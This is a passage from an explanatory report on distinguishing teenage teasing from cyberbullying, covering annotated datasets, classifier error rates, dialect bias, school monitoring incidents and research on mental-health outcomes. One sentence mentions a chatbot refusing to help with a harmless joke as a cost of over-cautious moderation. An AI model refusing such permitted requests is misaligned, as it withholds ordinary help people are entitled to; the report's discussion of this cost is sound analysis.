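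The researchers collected 1.3 million tweets and kept the original English ones that mentioned another account, which left 280,301. An existing classifier picked out 9,803 of these as aggressive, and 6,897 of those were still accessible when the annotators started work. The researchers then dropped tweets with a missing thread or no identifiable target, leaving 5,537.

Three paid online workers who had passed a short quiz judged each tweet. They could read the whole thread and up to 15 recent messages that the tweet's author had sent to other people in the thread. Half the time, they spent about a minute or less on a thread.

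The instructions defined repetition as at least two aggressive messages to the same target, from one or more people in the thread, so four classmates who each mocked Sam once would meet the definition. A message counted as intentionally harmful if its author meant it to distress the target or damage their image, and if the target did not go along with it as a joke. Under that rule, Sam's "lol" would be evidence that Leo meant no harm, even if Sam typed it only to end the conversation.

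The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each criterion. The table shows the annotators' agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It shows the classifiers' results as F1 scores, which combine precision (P), the share of flagged messages that the annotators had also labelled, and recall (R), the share of labelled messages that the classifier found. The formula is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

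| Criterion | Share of tweets | Agreement between annotators | F1 from text alone | F1 with all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | 74.8% | 0.23 | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Repetition | 6.6% | 0.18 | 9.4% | 28.7% |
| Harmful intent | 16.1% | 0.42 | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Visibility among peers | 30.1% | 0.51 | 25.5% | 45.5% |
| Author more powerful than target | 3.1% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 14.0% |
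| Target more powerful than author | 34.3% | 0.37 | 47.0% | 73.9% |

The text alone was enough to find aggressive language, but it was little help with the other criteria. For harmful intent, the classifier that used all the features had a precision of 55.3% and a recall of 52.7%. For every 100 messages that the annotators considered harmful in intent, it would find about 53 and wrongly flag about 43 others. Ziems and colleagues wanted F1 scores above 80% before anyone used such classifiers in practice, and they warned that theirs still flagged too much friendly banter.

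The added features describe the relationship between the two people. One compares how often each had mentioned the other. Senders of harmful messages tended to have written to the target more often than senders of harmless ones, while the targets of harmful messages had written back much less. This feature resembles the balance score for Leo and Sam, but it counts all messages instead of only teases.

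Another feature measures how similar the two people's past tweets are. The researchers turned each person's tweets into a list of weighted word counts and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 if the weighted words occur in the same proportions and 0 if the lists share no words. Aggressive messages were less likely to be meant to harm when the two people wrote about similar things. Friends often write about similar things, so the finding fits the idea that most rude remarks between friends are jokes. The feature would do little to protect Maya, because her three tormentors are close friends and probably write much as she does.

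The classifiers could often tell when a tweet's target was more powerful than its author, as when someone insults a celebrity, and this was their best result on power. They did badly at recognising a more powerful author, which is the imbalance found in bullying. The annotators also had trouble with this. They saw a more powerful author in only 3.1% of tweets and barely agreed on which ones.

The annotators also judged intuitively whether each tweet was cyberbullying. Their answers correlated with harmful intent (0.68) but not with the author having more power (−0.02). Like the Ontario pupils who defined a bully without mentioning power, they seem to have thought mainly about cruelty. The paper gives two figures for the share of tweets that most annotators considered cyberbullying, 0.7% and 10.5%. Both would probably be lower in ordinary messages, because the researchers had selected aggressive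 tweets. When bullying is rarer, a larger share of alerts are false alarms.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The classifiers used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on tweets from 2019, and current language models can follow a conversation in ways that word counts can't. But the low agreement between annotators also limits newer models, because they have no reliable answer to learn when three people who have read the same thread can't agree on who has more power.

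### Datasets of teenagers' conversations

Researchers have since paid more attention to whole conversations and to people's roles in them, but much of the real-world data is old. *Enhancing the Identification of Cyberbullying through Participant Roles* (2020) uses posts from 2013 on ASKfm, a question-and-answer site popular with adolescents. Linguists labelled each author as a harasser, a victim or a bystander who helped one side. Of the 5,380 posts related to cyberbullying, 3,576 came from harassers and only 24 from bystanders who assisted them, too few for a model to learn much about how such bystanders write.

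*Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) also uses posts from 2013 to 2015. The original labels covered only whole threads, so five annotators gave each comment a role and a severity score. These labels let researchers study who attacks and who defends, although teenagers' slang and habits have changed a good deal since then.

To collect messages more like those in private chats, Ollagnier and colleagues asked teenagers to role-play. For the first version of the French dataset, 142 pupils aged 16 to 18 at three high schools logged into a chat under their characters' names. Each role-play lasted 45 minutes and followed a scenario based on experiences that young people had described to researchers. In one scenario, two girls photograph an overweight classmate after a gym lesson and share the picture with the class.

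The pupils played bullies, the bullies' supporters, the victim's defenders and a mutual friend who tried to make peace. Researchers outside the room played the victims so that no pupil had to. The resulting 19 conversations have features that a single tweet lacks, such as several people writing at once and friends taking sides.

Their main weakness for telling teasing from bullying is that every scenario is about aggression, so a model trained on them would see few examples of friends happily insulting each other. A single session also can't show whether bullying continues over weeks, and Ollagnier and colleagues say this prevented them from identifying cyberbullying.

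The humour label is also of limited use. Annotators counted a message as humorous if it contained a laughing emoji or an expression such as "lol", or if it drew such a reaction, so they gave the label to a xenophobic insult about someone's French that ended in the equivalent of "lool". Their agreement was almost perfect, but it shows only that people can recognise signs of laughter, because the annotators did not have to decide whether the joke was friendly.

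Ollagnier (2024), in *CyberAgressionAdo-v2*, added labels for the purpose of each message, such as attacking, defending, encouraging an attack or making peace. Two annotators' agreement on purpose rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after Ollagnier revised the guidelines. The new guidelines tied a message's purpose to its author's assigned role, so only bullies and their supporters could be labelled as attacking, even when a victim started to act like a bully. Some of the extra agreement therefore probably came from knowing who was playing the bully, which moderators don't know in advance.

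The annotators still disagreed about how aggressive some messages were. Ollagnier gives the example of "gros", French for "fat", which can be very offensive in a chat about someone's weight but harmless between friends.

The latest version, which Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues (2025) describe in *CyberAgressionAdo-Large*, has 36 conversations and 5,789 messages. It keeps the labels of three annotators separate, so developers can see where they disagreed. Agreement on the messages' purpose was high, at 0.87, but the researchers believe that knowing the scenario influenced how annotators read the messages. One example of hidden aggression tells someone that nobody can compete with their style. That is sarcasm in a bullying scenario, but it might be a sincere compliment between friends.

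An Italian dataset of WhatsApp role-plays by pupils aged 12 to 13 comes closer to distinguishing teasing from bullying. According to Ollagnier and colleagues, its labels record whether an apparent insult is really a joke. But the pupils were still acting, so their insults may be jokes in a different sense from Leo's.

Some researchers now have language models write the conversations instead. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues compared an English version of the Italian role-plays with chats generated by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. The generated chats reproduced broad patterns, including the bullies' dominance over the victims. But GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, Grok-2 made the characters more aggressive, and Llama 3.3 made their roles less distinct. All three distorted how the conversations developed over time.

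Earlier work that Kazemi and colleagues cite found that classifiers trained on generated chats performed almost as well as those trained on the role-plays. This makes generated chats attractive, because they spare young people from acting out or reliving bullying. But the comparison is only valid for real chats if the role-plays are authentic. Generated chats could match the role-plays closely and still differ from what teenagers write when they aren't role-playing.

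### What newer models recognise

In *BullyBench*, Verma, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on conversations that Irish teenagers had written for the purpose. Twelve teenagers, mostly aged 15 to 16, added messages to bullying scenarios one after another and could rearrange what earlier participants had written. The resulting 10 conversations contained 553 messages, with details that adults might not have thought of, such as "unalived" for "died" and symbols in place of letters.

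The models had to decide whether each message came from a bully, a victim, a supporter of the bully or a defender. Llama 3.3, which received a few worked examples, had an average F1 score of 0.48 across the four roles (1 is perfect). GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two much older models that the researchers had trained for the task, scored similarly. Llama's score for victims was only 0.22, but the test contained about 25 messages from victims, so that figure is imprecise.

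All three models misclassified 94 of the messages. In one, a defender swears at the bullies, calls them stupid and says what they did was "so low". The models classified the defender as a bully or a bully's supporter. A moderation system with this fault might warn the only classmate who stood up for Sam.

Verma and colleagues conclude that classifying messages one at a time is not enough to identify roles. Their test therefore shows more about how removing context hurts classification than about what a language model could do with a whole chat. For ethical reasons, the teenagers also wrote everything from a bystander's point of view, so the conversations may lack some of the back-and-forth of a real confrontation.

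A model can misunderstand slang even when it has the whole chat. In *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested whether GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 could detect harassment and manipulation hidden in 100 recent expressions used by Generation Alpha, which they define as people born from 2010 to 2024. Leo and Sam, at 14, would belong to this generation. So does Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade when she presented the paper, according to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*.

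404 Media reports that the study also tested young people, parents and professional moderators. It compared how well people and models understood the phrases, recognised the context of a comment and judged the risks. Both the models and the parents struggled with the slang, according to YPulse's *Leading AI models are struggling to understand Gen Alpha slang* (2025).

The phrase "let him cook", an example from YPulse, can be supportive or mocking. If Leo starts a long explanation of why Sam's haircut is a disaster, a friend who writes "let him cook" may be egging Leo on or making fun of him. A slang dictionary would give a model both meanings, but to choose between them the model would need information about how the friends usually talk. Newer models have probably been trained on more of this slang, but teenagers will also have invented more, so the 2025 result is a weak guide to current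 performance.

*Policy Over Purpose*, an audit from November 2026, examines how well AI models adapt to reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have taken over for use among themselves. This problem is close to that of recognising teasing. The audit compares four specialised moderation models with general-purpose ones. The models tested include Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o, which were no longer among the strongest when the audit appeared.

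The audit also quotes a policy that defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". This definition does not mention repetition, power or the target's wishes, so a model that applied it literally could flag two friends who enjoy insulting each other. Some apparent failures to recognise banter may therefore come from the policy rather than the model.

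None of these evaluations tests a current model on teenagers' real private conversations. The ASKfm and Instagram posts are real, but they are public and more than a decade old. The Irish chats are recent, but teenagers wrote them for a study, and the slang test used selected expressions. Companies may have run better tests on their own data without publishing the results.

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than Llama 3.3 and may well be better at recognising banter, so they may not share its faults. But their success at other difficult tasks doesn't show that they can understand a 14-year-old's group chat.

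### Why outsiders cannot label the harm

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and researchers judge it by how often it matches those labels. The labellers are usually outsiders who read the text, but the harm a message does depends on the person it is aimed at.

Suppose three annotators read Leo's joke and Sam's "lol", and all three label the exchange harmless. But Sam was hurt and wears a hat the next day. A model scored against those labels is marked right for repeating the annotators' mistake and wrong for correctly suspecting harm, so no improvement in its score would reveal the problem.

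More context helps, but not with every judgement. Verma and colleagues showed some annotators the two messages before the one they had to label and showed others the previous five. Agreement was 0.08 higher on average with five. Disagreements about whether aggression was open or veiled fell from 96 to 50, but disagreements about whether a message was an attack or a defence rose from 12 to 19, apparently because the extra messages gave annotators new reasons to doubt who had started it.

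Younger annotators would understand more of the slang. Verma and colleagues cite research on the Italian role-plays in which young people's labels often differed from experts' labels, which is a reason not to rely on adults alone. But a teenager reading someone else's chat is still an outsider. The French role-plays had no real target to consult, because researchers played the victims.

Researchers would do better to ask the person on the receiving end. They could invite groups of friends to share a chat and have each member privately rate the jokes about them, once the same evening and again a week later to see whether their view had changed. Everyone in the chat would have to consent, along with the parents of younger members. Groups in which someone is being bullied would probably be the least willing to take part. Kazemi and colleagues also point to legal limits on the use of minors'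 conversations and to the risk of making young people relive painful events.

Even without the target's own ratings, separate labels for the sender and the recipient would be an improvement. Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho (2025), in *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models*, describe such a scheme for trolling (posting messages to provoke people). Its four labels cover the sender's intention, whether the sender hides it, how the person who replies interprets it, and how that person responds.

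For the haircut joke, the labels would be that Leo meant it kindly, that he did not hide this, that Sam took it as mockery and that Sam replied "lol". An outside annotator could be sure only of the reply. But the scheme would at least let annotators label Sam's interpretation separately from Leo's intention, whereas a single label of "bullying" or "not bullying" combines the two.

### Recording what a system does not know

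A developer could ask a model to record each criterion as present, absent or unknown, instead of giving a single verdict. The table shows two invented outputs for the chat between Leo and Sam. The first is based only on the lawnmower joke and the "lol", while the second also draws on the previous month of the group chat. In that month, Leo made ten earlier jokes about Sam's hair, Sam never teased him, and nine days before the lawnmower joke Sam wrote "can we drop the hair thing".

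| Criterion | From the two messages | With a month of the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation about the target | Present: the haircut | Present: the haircut |
| Playfulness markers | Present: exaggeration and a skull emoji | Present: exaggeration and a skull emoji |
| Intent to hurt | Unknown | Unknown, but Leo continued after an objection |
| Reciprocity | Unknown | Absent in this chat: Sam never teases Leo |
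| Power imbalance | Unknown | Unknown: the other two members rarely comment |
| Repetition | Unknown | Present: eleven jokes on one subject |
| Request to stop | Unknown | Present: nine days ago |
| Harm to the target | Unknown: "lol" fits amusement or discomfort | Unknown, but the request makes it more likely |

Six of the eight entries in the first output are unknown. A classifier limited to "bullying" and "not bullying" would hide this, and a moderator might take its answer as fact. The second output shows that Leo kept joking about something Sam had asked him to drop, which is more useful than an unexplained probability. It still does not settle whether Leo is bullying Sam.

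A system should record a feature such as repetition as "absent" only if it has read the messages where the evidence would appear and found none. Two messages aren't enough to rule out repetition, because they may be an excerpt from a longer history. Developers could test for this error by taking a conversation that contains repeated jokes and removing the earlier ones from the input. The system should then change its entry for repetition from "present" to "unknown", not "absent".

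Even when the system marks reciprocity as "absent", that applies only to the messages it can read, and Sam may still tease Leo at lunch. The entry should therefore name the chat and the dates it covers, so that a counsellor knows what to ask about.

A tidy table can also make guesses look more reliable than they are. The model might miss a joke that never mentions hair, or classify "can we drop the hair thing" as playful. Researchers would need to check each row separately, as Ziems and colleagues did with their criteria. They could check the number of jokes against the chat, but they would have to ask Sam whether the entry for harm was right.

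## The harm done by intervening too often

A developer who worries about missing bullying can make a system act on weaker signs, but the system will then raise more false alarms by treating harmless teasing as bullying. The argument against this is that playful teasing has social value, teenagers learn its limits by practising it, false alarms interrupt it, and some teenagers are harmed much more than others.

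There is direct evidence that teasing can be valuable and that classifiers make more mistakes about some groups' language, but the claim about practice is mostly an inference. How much a false alarm interrupts depends on what the system does next.

### What a lost joke costs

Most of the evidence for the value of teasing comes from people's own accounts. The Ontario students could all recall teasing that had felt playful, and the fraternity members became better friends after teasing one another, though they might have done so anyway. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a less familiar benefit, citing research on drag queens in the United States, for whom mock insults are a friendly way of learning to cope with real hostility. A widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many of the drag queens' Twitter accounts more toxic than those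 of white nationalists.

This evidence shows that some teasing does people good, but it doesn't measure the harm of hiding a single joke. Leo would soon get over losing the lawnmower line. If a system hid one joke in twenty, the four friends would probably start to talk differently or move to another app.

Teenagers plausibly learn the limits of teasing through practice. Leo jokes about Sam's haircut, sees Sam wince and avoids the subject next time. But teenagers also get better at reading other people as they grow up, and a study that only compares younger with older children can't separate the effect of practice from that of age. Practice can also teach the wrong lesson, as when Leo takes Sam's "lol" to mean that haircut jokes are welcome. Even when the teaser learns the right lesson, the target gets hurt in the process, as the girl with the stammer did.

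The inference is stronger for what adolescents learn from a filter. If a system hides Leo's joke before Sam reads it, Leo learns which words trigger the filter but not how Sam would have reacted to the joke.

### How an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 messages, 100 are bullying. A classifier correctly flags 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 messages. Of its 585 flags, 90 are correct, about 15%.

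The share of flags that are correct is pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of messages that are bullying, r is the share of bullying that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Only one of these changes at a time in the table.

| Invented case | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original batch | 90 | 495 | 15% |
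| The classifier catches all the bullying | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| The classifier clears 99% of harmless messages | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% of messages are bullying | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 0.1% of messages are bullying | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Catching the last ten bullying messages hardly changes the result. Correctly clearing more harmless messages helps far more, because they are much more numerous and cause the false alarms. The table also shows why a test can mislead a developer. Researchers often select aggressive messages for their datasets, and a classifier whose flags are right two times in three on such a dataset could be wrong almost every time it flags a message in an ordinary group chat.

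At the invented error rate, a pupil who sent 2,000 harmless messages in a semester, about as many as in the study the National Institute of Justice described, would set off 100 false alarms, or roughly one every school day. Real errors would be less evenly spread, with many more for friends who greet each other with insults than for a pupil who mostly writes about homework.

If the system mistakenly flags Leo's joke but only asks him to reread it, he loses a few seconds before sending it anyway. A chatbot that refuses to help with a harmless joke wastes slightly more of his time. The harm is much greater if the system hides the message, warns Leo or reports him to his school.

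### Would a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

A school or company could have an adult check every flag before acting on it, but research on play fighting gives some reason to doubt that adults recognise play well enough for this to help.

The 30 teachers who answered a questionnaire for Schafer and Smith's *Teachers' perceptions of play fighting and real fighting in primary school* (1996) thought that nearly a third of play fights would turn into real ones. But when researchers watched 44 boys aged six to eight in Sheffield, only 1% of play fights became serious, according to *When is a fight not a fight?* in Tes, a British magazine for teachers.

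Tes describes the teachers' estimate differently, as the share of real fights that began as play. The estimate would have been far too high on that measure as well. The teachers thought play fights were about twice as common as real ones. At that ratio, there would be 200 play fights for every 100 real ones, and the 1% of play fights that turn real would account for only two of those 100.

Peter Smith, one of the researchers, suggested that teachers were thinking of a few troublemakers, whose play fights turn nasty more often. A school counsellor could easily make the same mistake about teasing, because pupils tell her about the jokes that upset someone. Someone who reviews automated flags might make the opposite mistake. If 85% of the flags are false alarms, the reviewer may get used to dismissing them.

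The teachers were better at judging fights in front of them. When they watched films of 20 fights, some playful and some real, they tended to agree with children aged five to seven about which were real. In the playground, they found it hard to tell about a third of the time, sometimes because children gave them false information and sometimes because they had missed part of what happened. A moderator who sees one message from a long chat has also missed part of what happened, and a counsellor who has to rely on what Leo tells her may be getting false information.

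The comparison helps explain how adults go wrong, but the 1% figure doesn't apply to teasing. A play fight usually looks different once it turns real, and Tes advises teachers to check whether the children are smiling, whether the blows are landing and whether a crowd has gathered. Hurtful teasing can look exactly like harmless teasing, and a joke in a group chat has a crowd from the start, whether or not it is hurtful. The Sheffield boys were also about half Leo's age.

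Preschool teachers often mistake rough play for aggression and generally stop it, according to *Preschool teachers' perceptions of rough and tumble play vs. aggression* (2015). A reviewer with the same habit would fail to catch many of the classifier's false alarms.

### What happened when schools monitored pupils

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a school that handled an alert very badly. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tanned complexion and called her "Mexican", which she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". She wrote this in a chat linked to her school email, which the school monitored with a product called Gaggle.

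Police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother and her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell, unable to speak to her parents. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Her mother called the message wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was not a threat.

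The girl who was punished had just been mocked by her friends about her skin, but the adults treated the message as a possible threat of violence. The case therefore doesn't show how well the software recognises bullying. Most of the harm also came after the alert. A Tennessee law passed that year required schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". Still, a system's designers can't assume that everyone who receives an alert will respond sensibly.

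Monitoring can also get students in trouble for things they wrote and then deleted. A pupil at a Florida school told Lurye that two students had typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert, another monitoring product, detected it, and staff took the students away about five minutes later. A threat may justify a quick check even after its writer deletes it. But if the same software looked for cruel jokes, it would catch teenagers who wrote one, thought about how it would feel to read it, and decided not to send it.

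Figures on false alarms are rare because the companies don't publish them. Lurye reports some from Lawrence, Kansas, which the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. Gaggle's monitoring software flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the school district in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

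Deepfake Watch, an online publication, quotes the district's list of what the software should detect, which includes cyberbullying, self-harm, drug use and threats. The two-thirds figure covers all of these, so it doesn't show how often the software mistook teasing for bullying. It also doesn't show how many harmless messages the software cleared. If pupils had produced a million documents and messages, the roughly 800 false alarms would mean that the software had wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand, even though two-thirds of its alerts were wrong.

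Officials in Lawrence reply that the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. This is a serious defence of looking for such threats, since most parents would accept many pointless alerts about essays if another alert saved a child's life. But it doesn't justify the false alarms that come from looking for rude jokes, because a school could stop looking for those and keep the alerts about suicide and violence.

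Monitoring can affect friendships even when it raises no alarm. In a Brookings Institution analysis, *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, Ray and Boitey (2026) write that students report trusting adults less because of school surveillance and being less willing to talk about problems at home or signs that a friend is in crisis. In another Brookings piece, *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, Hurkadli and Stewart (2026) cite conversations in which students told the American Civil Liberties Union that classroom surveillance had harmed their communication with friends.

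These are students' impressions of surveillance in general, and Ray and Boitey focus mostly on cameras and risk scores. If the impressions are right, though, better classifiers would solve only part of the problem, because friends who know that an adult may read their chat have a reason to joke less, however accurate the software is. Ray and Boitey want companies to publish their error rates and submit to outside testing before a school adopts a product, which would at least let schools weigh the false alarms against the benefits.

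### Whose jokes set off the alarms

Ray and Boitey cite a 2025 study which found that surveillance technology was more common in large, urban high schools with more low-income pupils and more pupils from ethnic minorities. A system may also make more mistakes with some pupils' writing than with others'.

The best-documented case is African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Sap and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the people who had labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya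 and Weber, 2019) found a bias against African American English in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

A difference of that size matters a great deal when bullying is rare. If the hypothetical classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless messages in one dialect instead of 5%, it would raise 990 false alarms per 10,000 messages, and only 8% of its flags would be correct.

Older classifiers of this kind are still available. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used one and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Language models know much more about dialects, but knowing a dialect's grammar is different from recognizing its jokes. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested models on 100 interview excerpts.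 Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason before answering, detected five grammatical features of the dialect with an average F1 score of 0.91, but the test did not cover tone.

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested how models read emotion. Their example is "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which is often banter in African American communities. They collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they relied only on African American annotators fluent in it.

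GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in tweets with many dialect features as in the others. It also missed joy four times as often, although its average miss rate for joy was only about 9%. SpanEmo, an older and popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the tweets with many dialect features and 25% of the rest. The models' answers were also more closely associated with profanity than those of annotators fluent in the dialect. A moderation system that treated anger as a sign of bullying would repeat these mistakes when judging teasing. But the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only three annotators were fluent in the dialect.

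Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge. *Policy Over Purpose* compared eight language models' judgements of 300 posts with those of people from the communities the slurs target. On the usual scale of agreement, where 0 is chance, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the n-word, where only one model scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a model built to check conversations between people and chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of the three slurs in the study.

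The people who labelled the posts often disagreed too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 21 completed sets of labels for the dataset they created in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. Agreement among annotators was 0.06 for posts containing the n-word, barely better than chance. The community may therefore have no settled view on some of the posts that the models seemed to get wrong. The annotators were also adults recruited through professional groups in AI, and teenagers might label the posts differently.

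*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) suggests that merely mentioning a group now causes few false alarms. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current models on sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people in the full test, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of that gap disappeared when the wording was the same, because 8 of the 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. But the study didn't vary the writer's dialect, so it can't show that the problem Sap and colleagues found has gone.

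The study also found that another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, misclassified 27 of 173 messages that quoted a hateful remark in order to object to it. False alarms like these could affect anyone who defends a friend. In a class chat, a girl who quotes a cruel joke to say it isn't funny could get a warning along with the boy who made it.

Telling a model to be more tolerant can also make it more lenient toward derogatory posts. *Policy Over Purpose* reports a test in which the researchers added a line to one model's instructions saying that reclaimed language was acceptable. The model's average estimate that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It raised fewer false alarms mainly because it had become more lenient about everything. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company called Tuteliq, point out that lower sensitivity to a dialect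 also leaves its speakers with less protection from real abuse.

The pupils who face the most false alarms may also have the most to gain from protection. Ray and Boitey cite a survey in which 37% of Black and 40% of Hispanic secondary students agreed that they were safe from violence at school, compared with 53% of white students. The evidence that false alarms affect some groups more than others is strong for older classifiers and for reclaimed slurs, but it is still an inference that this happens when current models read ordinary teasing between teenagers.

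### Reading more of the chat

A system could avoid many of these mistakes if it knew more about the people in the chat. A month of messages might show that Sam and Leo insult each other every day and both enjoy it. But those messages would also include family quarrels, secrets and conversations between friends who had no part in the teasing.

One compromise is to open the history only after the system flags a message. In the invented batch, the system would open 585 histories. Suppose checking the histories cleared 80% of the false alarms and kept all 90 correct flags. Then 99 false alarms would remain, and 48% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the system would have searched 495 private histories because of harmless messages.

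Intervening needlessly can out a pupil to his parents, which can be worse than embarrassment. Hurkadli and Stewart note that a growing number of US states require schools to tell parents about a pupil's sexuality or gender identity. A counsellor who reads a month of messages to check a joke about a boy's crush might learn that he is gay, and might then have to tell his parents. The two main federal privacy laws give teenagers little protection. One covers only children under 13, and neither generally requires companies to collect as little data as they can.

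More context doesn't guarantee better judgement either. *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that scans teenagers' private messages for risks. Its cyberbullying classifiers were 82% accurate on single messages and 68% accurate on whole conversations. Because the two tasks differ, the figures don't show that context made the judgements worse, but developers can't assume that it will improve them.

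The dashboard's approach to consent is more promising. Teenagers choose whether to upload their messages and can correct the system's labels. The 33 online safety experts Ma and colleagues interviewed still saw a conflict between the system's need for data and teenagers' privacy. Sam's consent also wouldn't cover Leo and the others, whose messages would be included if Sam uploaded the group chat.

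Supporters of monitoring reasonably reply that many targets never ask for help, as the pupils who laughed along in the interview studies show, and that a teenager like Sam may find it easier to answer a counsellor's question than to start the conversation. Light monitoring might look only for repeated jokes about the same person and alert a counsellor without involving the police or anyone who punishes pupils. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software, told Lurye that the software helps understaffed schools notice early signs of bullying and be "proactive rather than punitive".

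This reply, like the claim about practice, rests on inference. The dozens of threats detected in Lawrence concerned suicide and violence, so they don't show that monitoring finds bullied pupils who stay silent. If surveillance makes pupils less willing to confide in adults, a school might find some targets who would never have spoken up but miss others who would have. Researchers could test this by introducing monitoring in some schools before others and asking pupils in both groups, anonymously, whether anyone had bullied them and whether an adult had helped.

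The result would probably depend on where the bullying happens. Pupils who know the school reads their accounts can joke on another app, and those who most want to hide what they are doing have the strongest reason to switch.

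## The harm done by intervening too seldom

A developer who takes complaints about false alarms seriously will probably make the system more tolerant of banter. The argument against this is that peer victimization does lasting harm. Targets often hide it, and bullies can use "only joking" as cover, so a more tolerant system will miss serious cases.

The claim about hiding already has some support from pupils who laughed along with jokes they hated. The claim about lasting harm has much more research behind it but is easy to overstate.

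### Mental health in later years

*Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth* (Giuliani, Petruccelli and D'Urso, 2025) reviews 24 studies that measured young people's mental health at least three months after they were victimized. Most of the studies followed the same people over time. They examined depression (17 studies), anxiety (10), symptoms of trauma (8), and self-harm or suicidality (5). The evidence was strongest for depression and anxiety and less consistent for self-harm.

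In one of the longer studies, Winding and colleagues (2020) asked 1,790 young Danes at ages 15 and 18 whether they had been bullied, and measured depression at 28. The odds of depression were 1.8 times as high for those bullied at one of the two ages as for those bullied at neither, and 2.7 times as high for those bullied at both. If, for example, 10 in every 100 people bullied at neither age had depression at 28, then about 17 in 100 of those bullied at one age and 23 in 100 of those bullied at both would have it.

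These estimates are rough. The margin of error for people bullied at both ages runs from 1.5 to 4.8. Two analyses of the same 1,420 young Americans also differed, presumably because the teams made different choices about whom to compare and what to adjust for. Copeland and colleagues (2013) found that bullying multiplied the odds of later depression by 2.3, with a margin of error that included no difference, while Lereya and colleagues (2015) put the figure at 4.7.

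Some studies found no clear link between bullying and later emotional problems. A Romanian study that ended with 102 pupils found no significant effect after six or twelve months, but it was too small to rule one out. Among South African adolescents living with HIV, victimization did not significantly predict depression 18 months later. Giuliani and colleagues suggest that other sources of stress may outweigh the effect of bullying in such hard circumstances.

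### Does victimization cause the harm?

The studies show that victimization often comes before poor mental health, but it may not be the cause. Trouble at home could make a boy both an easier target and more prone to depression. A girl who is already withdrawn may be bullied because she has few friends to defend her. The Danish study adjusted for family functioning and close friendships, but Giuliani and colleagues do not list earlier depression among its adjustments.

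Other studies did adjust for earlier symptoms. Wright and Wachs (2019) followed 416 American pupils aged 12 or 13 at the start. Those who had experienced more online victimization were lonelier and had more symptoms of depression and anxiety a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health and face-to-face victimization. The links were modest, and stronger among pupils who felt they didn't belong at their school.

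Adjusting for pupils' earlier depression can still mislead in either direction. It can't remove the effect of causes that nobody measured, and if bullying had already made some pupils depressed before the study began, it would hide part of the harm. Over 70% of the studies also relied entirely on young people's own reports, and depressed teenagers may remember more cruelty. Giuliani and colleagues conclude that these studies can't establish causation, and add that journals may have been less willing to publish null results.

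The evidence on eating problems has a similar weakness. *The impact of teasing and bullying victimization on disordered eating* (Day, Bussey and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 79 papers on adolescents and found that those who had been teased or bullied were generally more likely to have disordered eating and a negative body image. The link appeared more consistently in studies that took all their measurements at one time than in studies that followed adolescents over time.

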